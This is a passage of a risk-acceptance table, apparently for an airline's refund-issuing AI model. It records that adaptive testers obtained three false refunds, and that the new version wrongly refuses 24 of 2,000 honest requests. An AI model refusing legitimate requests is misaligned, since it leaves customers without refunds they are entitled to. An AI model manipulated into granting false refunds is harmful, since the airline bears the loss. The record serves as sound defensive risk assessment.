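| Testers free to adapt | Three refunds in 40 hours, all below €200 |
| Regressions | Of 2,000 honest requests, the new version wrongly refuses 24 that the old one granted, and grants 8 that the old one wrongly refused. Refused customers can ask for a person |
| Copies not reached | One travel agency runs the old weights on its own servers until 31 March. It has the €200 limit |
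| State | Mitigated to a stated rate, with the remaining risk accepted |
| Accepted by | The airline's head of customer service, for losses up to €2,100 a year, with a review after six months |
| Reopen if | Four or more false refunds occur in a month, any false refund exceeds €200, somebody publishes a method that works, or the model, system prompt or refund tool changes and the tests no longer pass |
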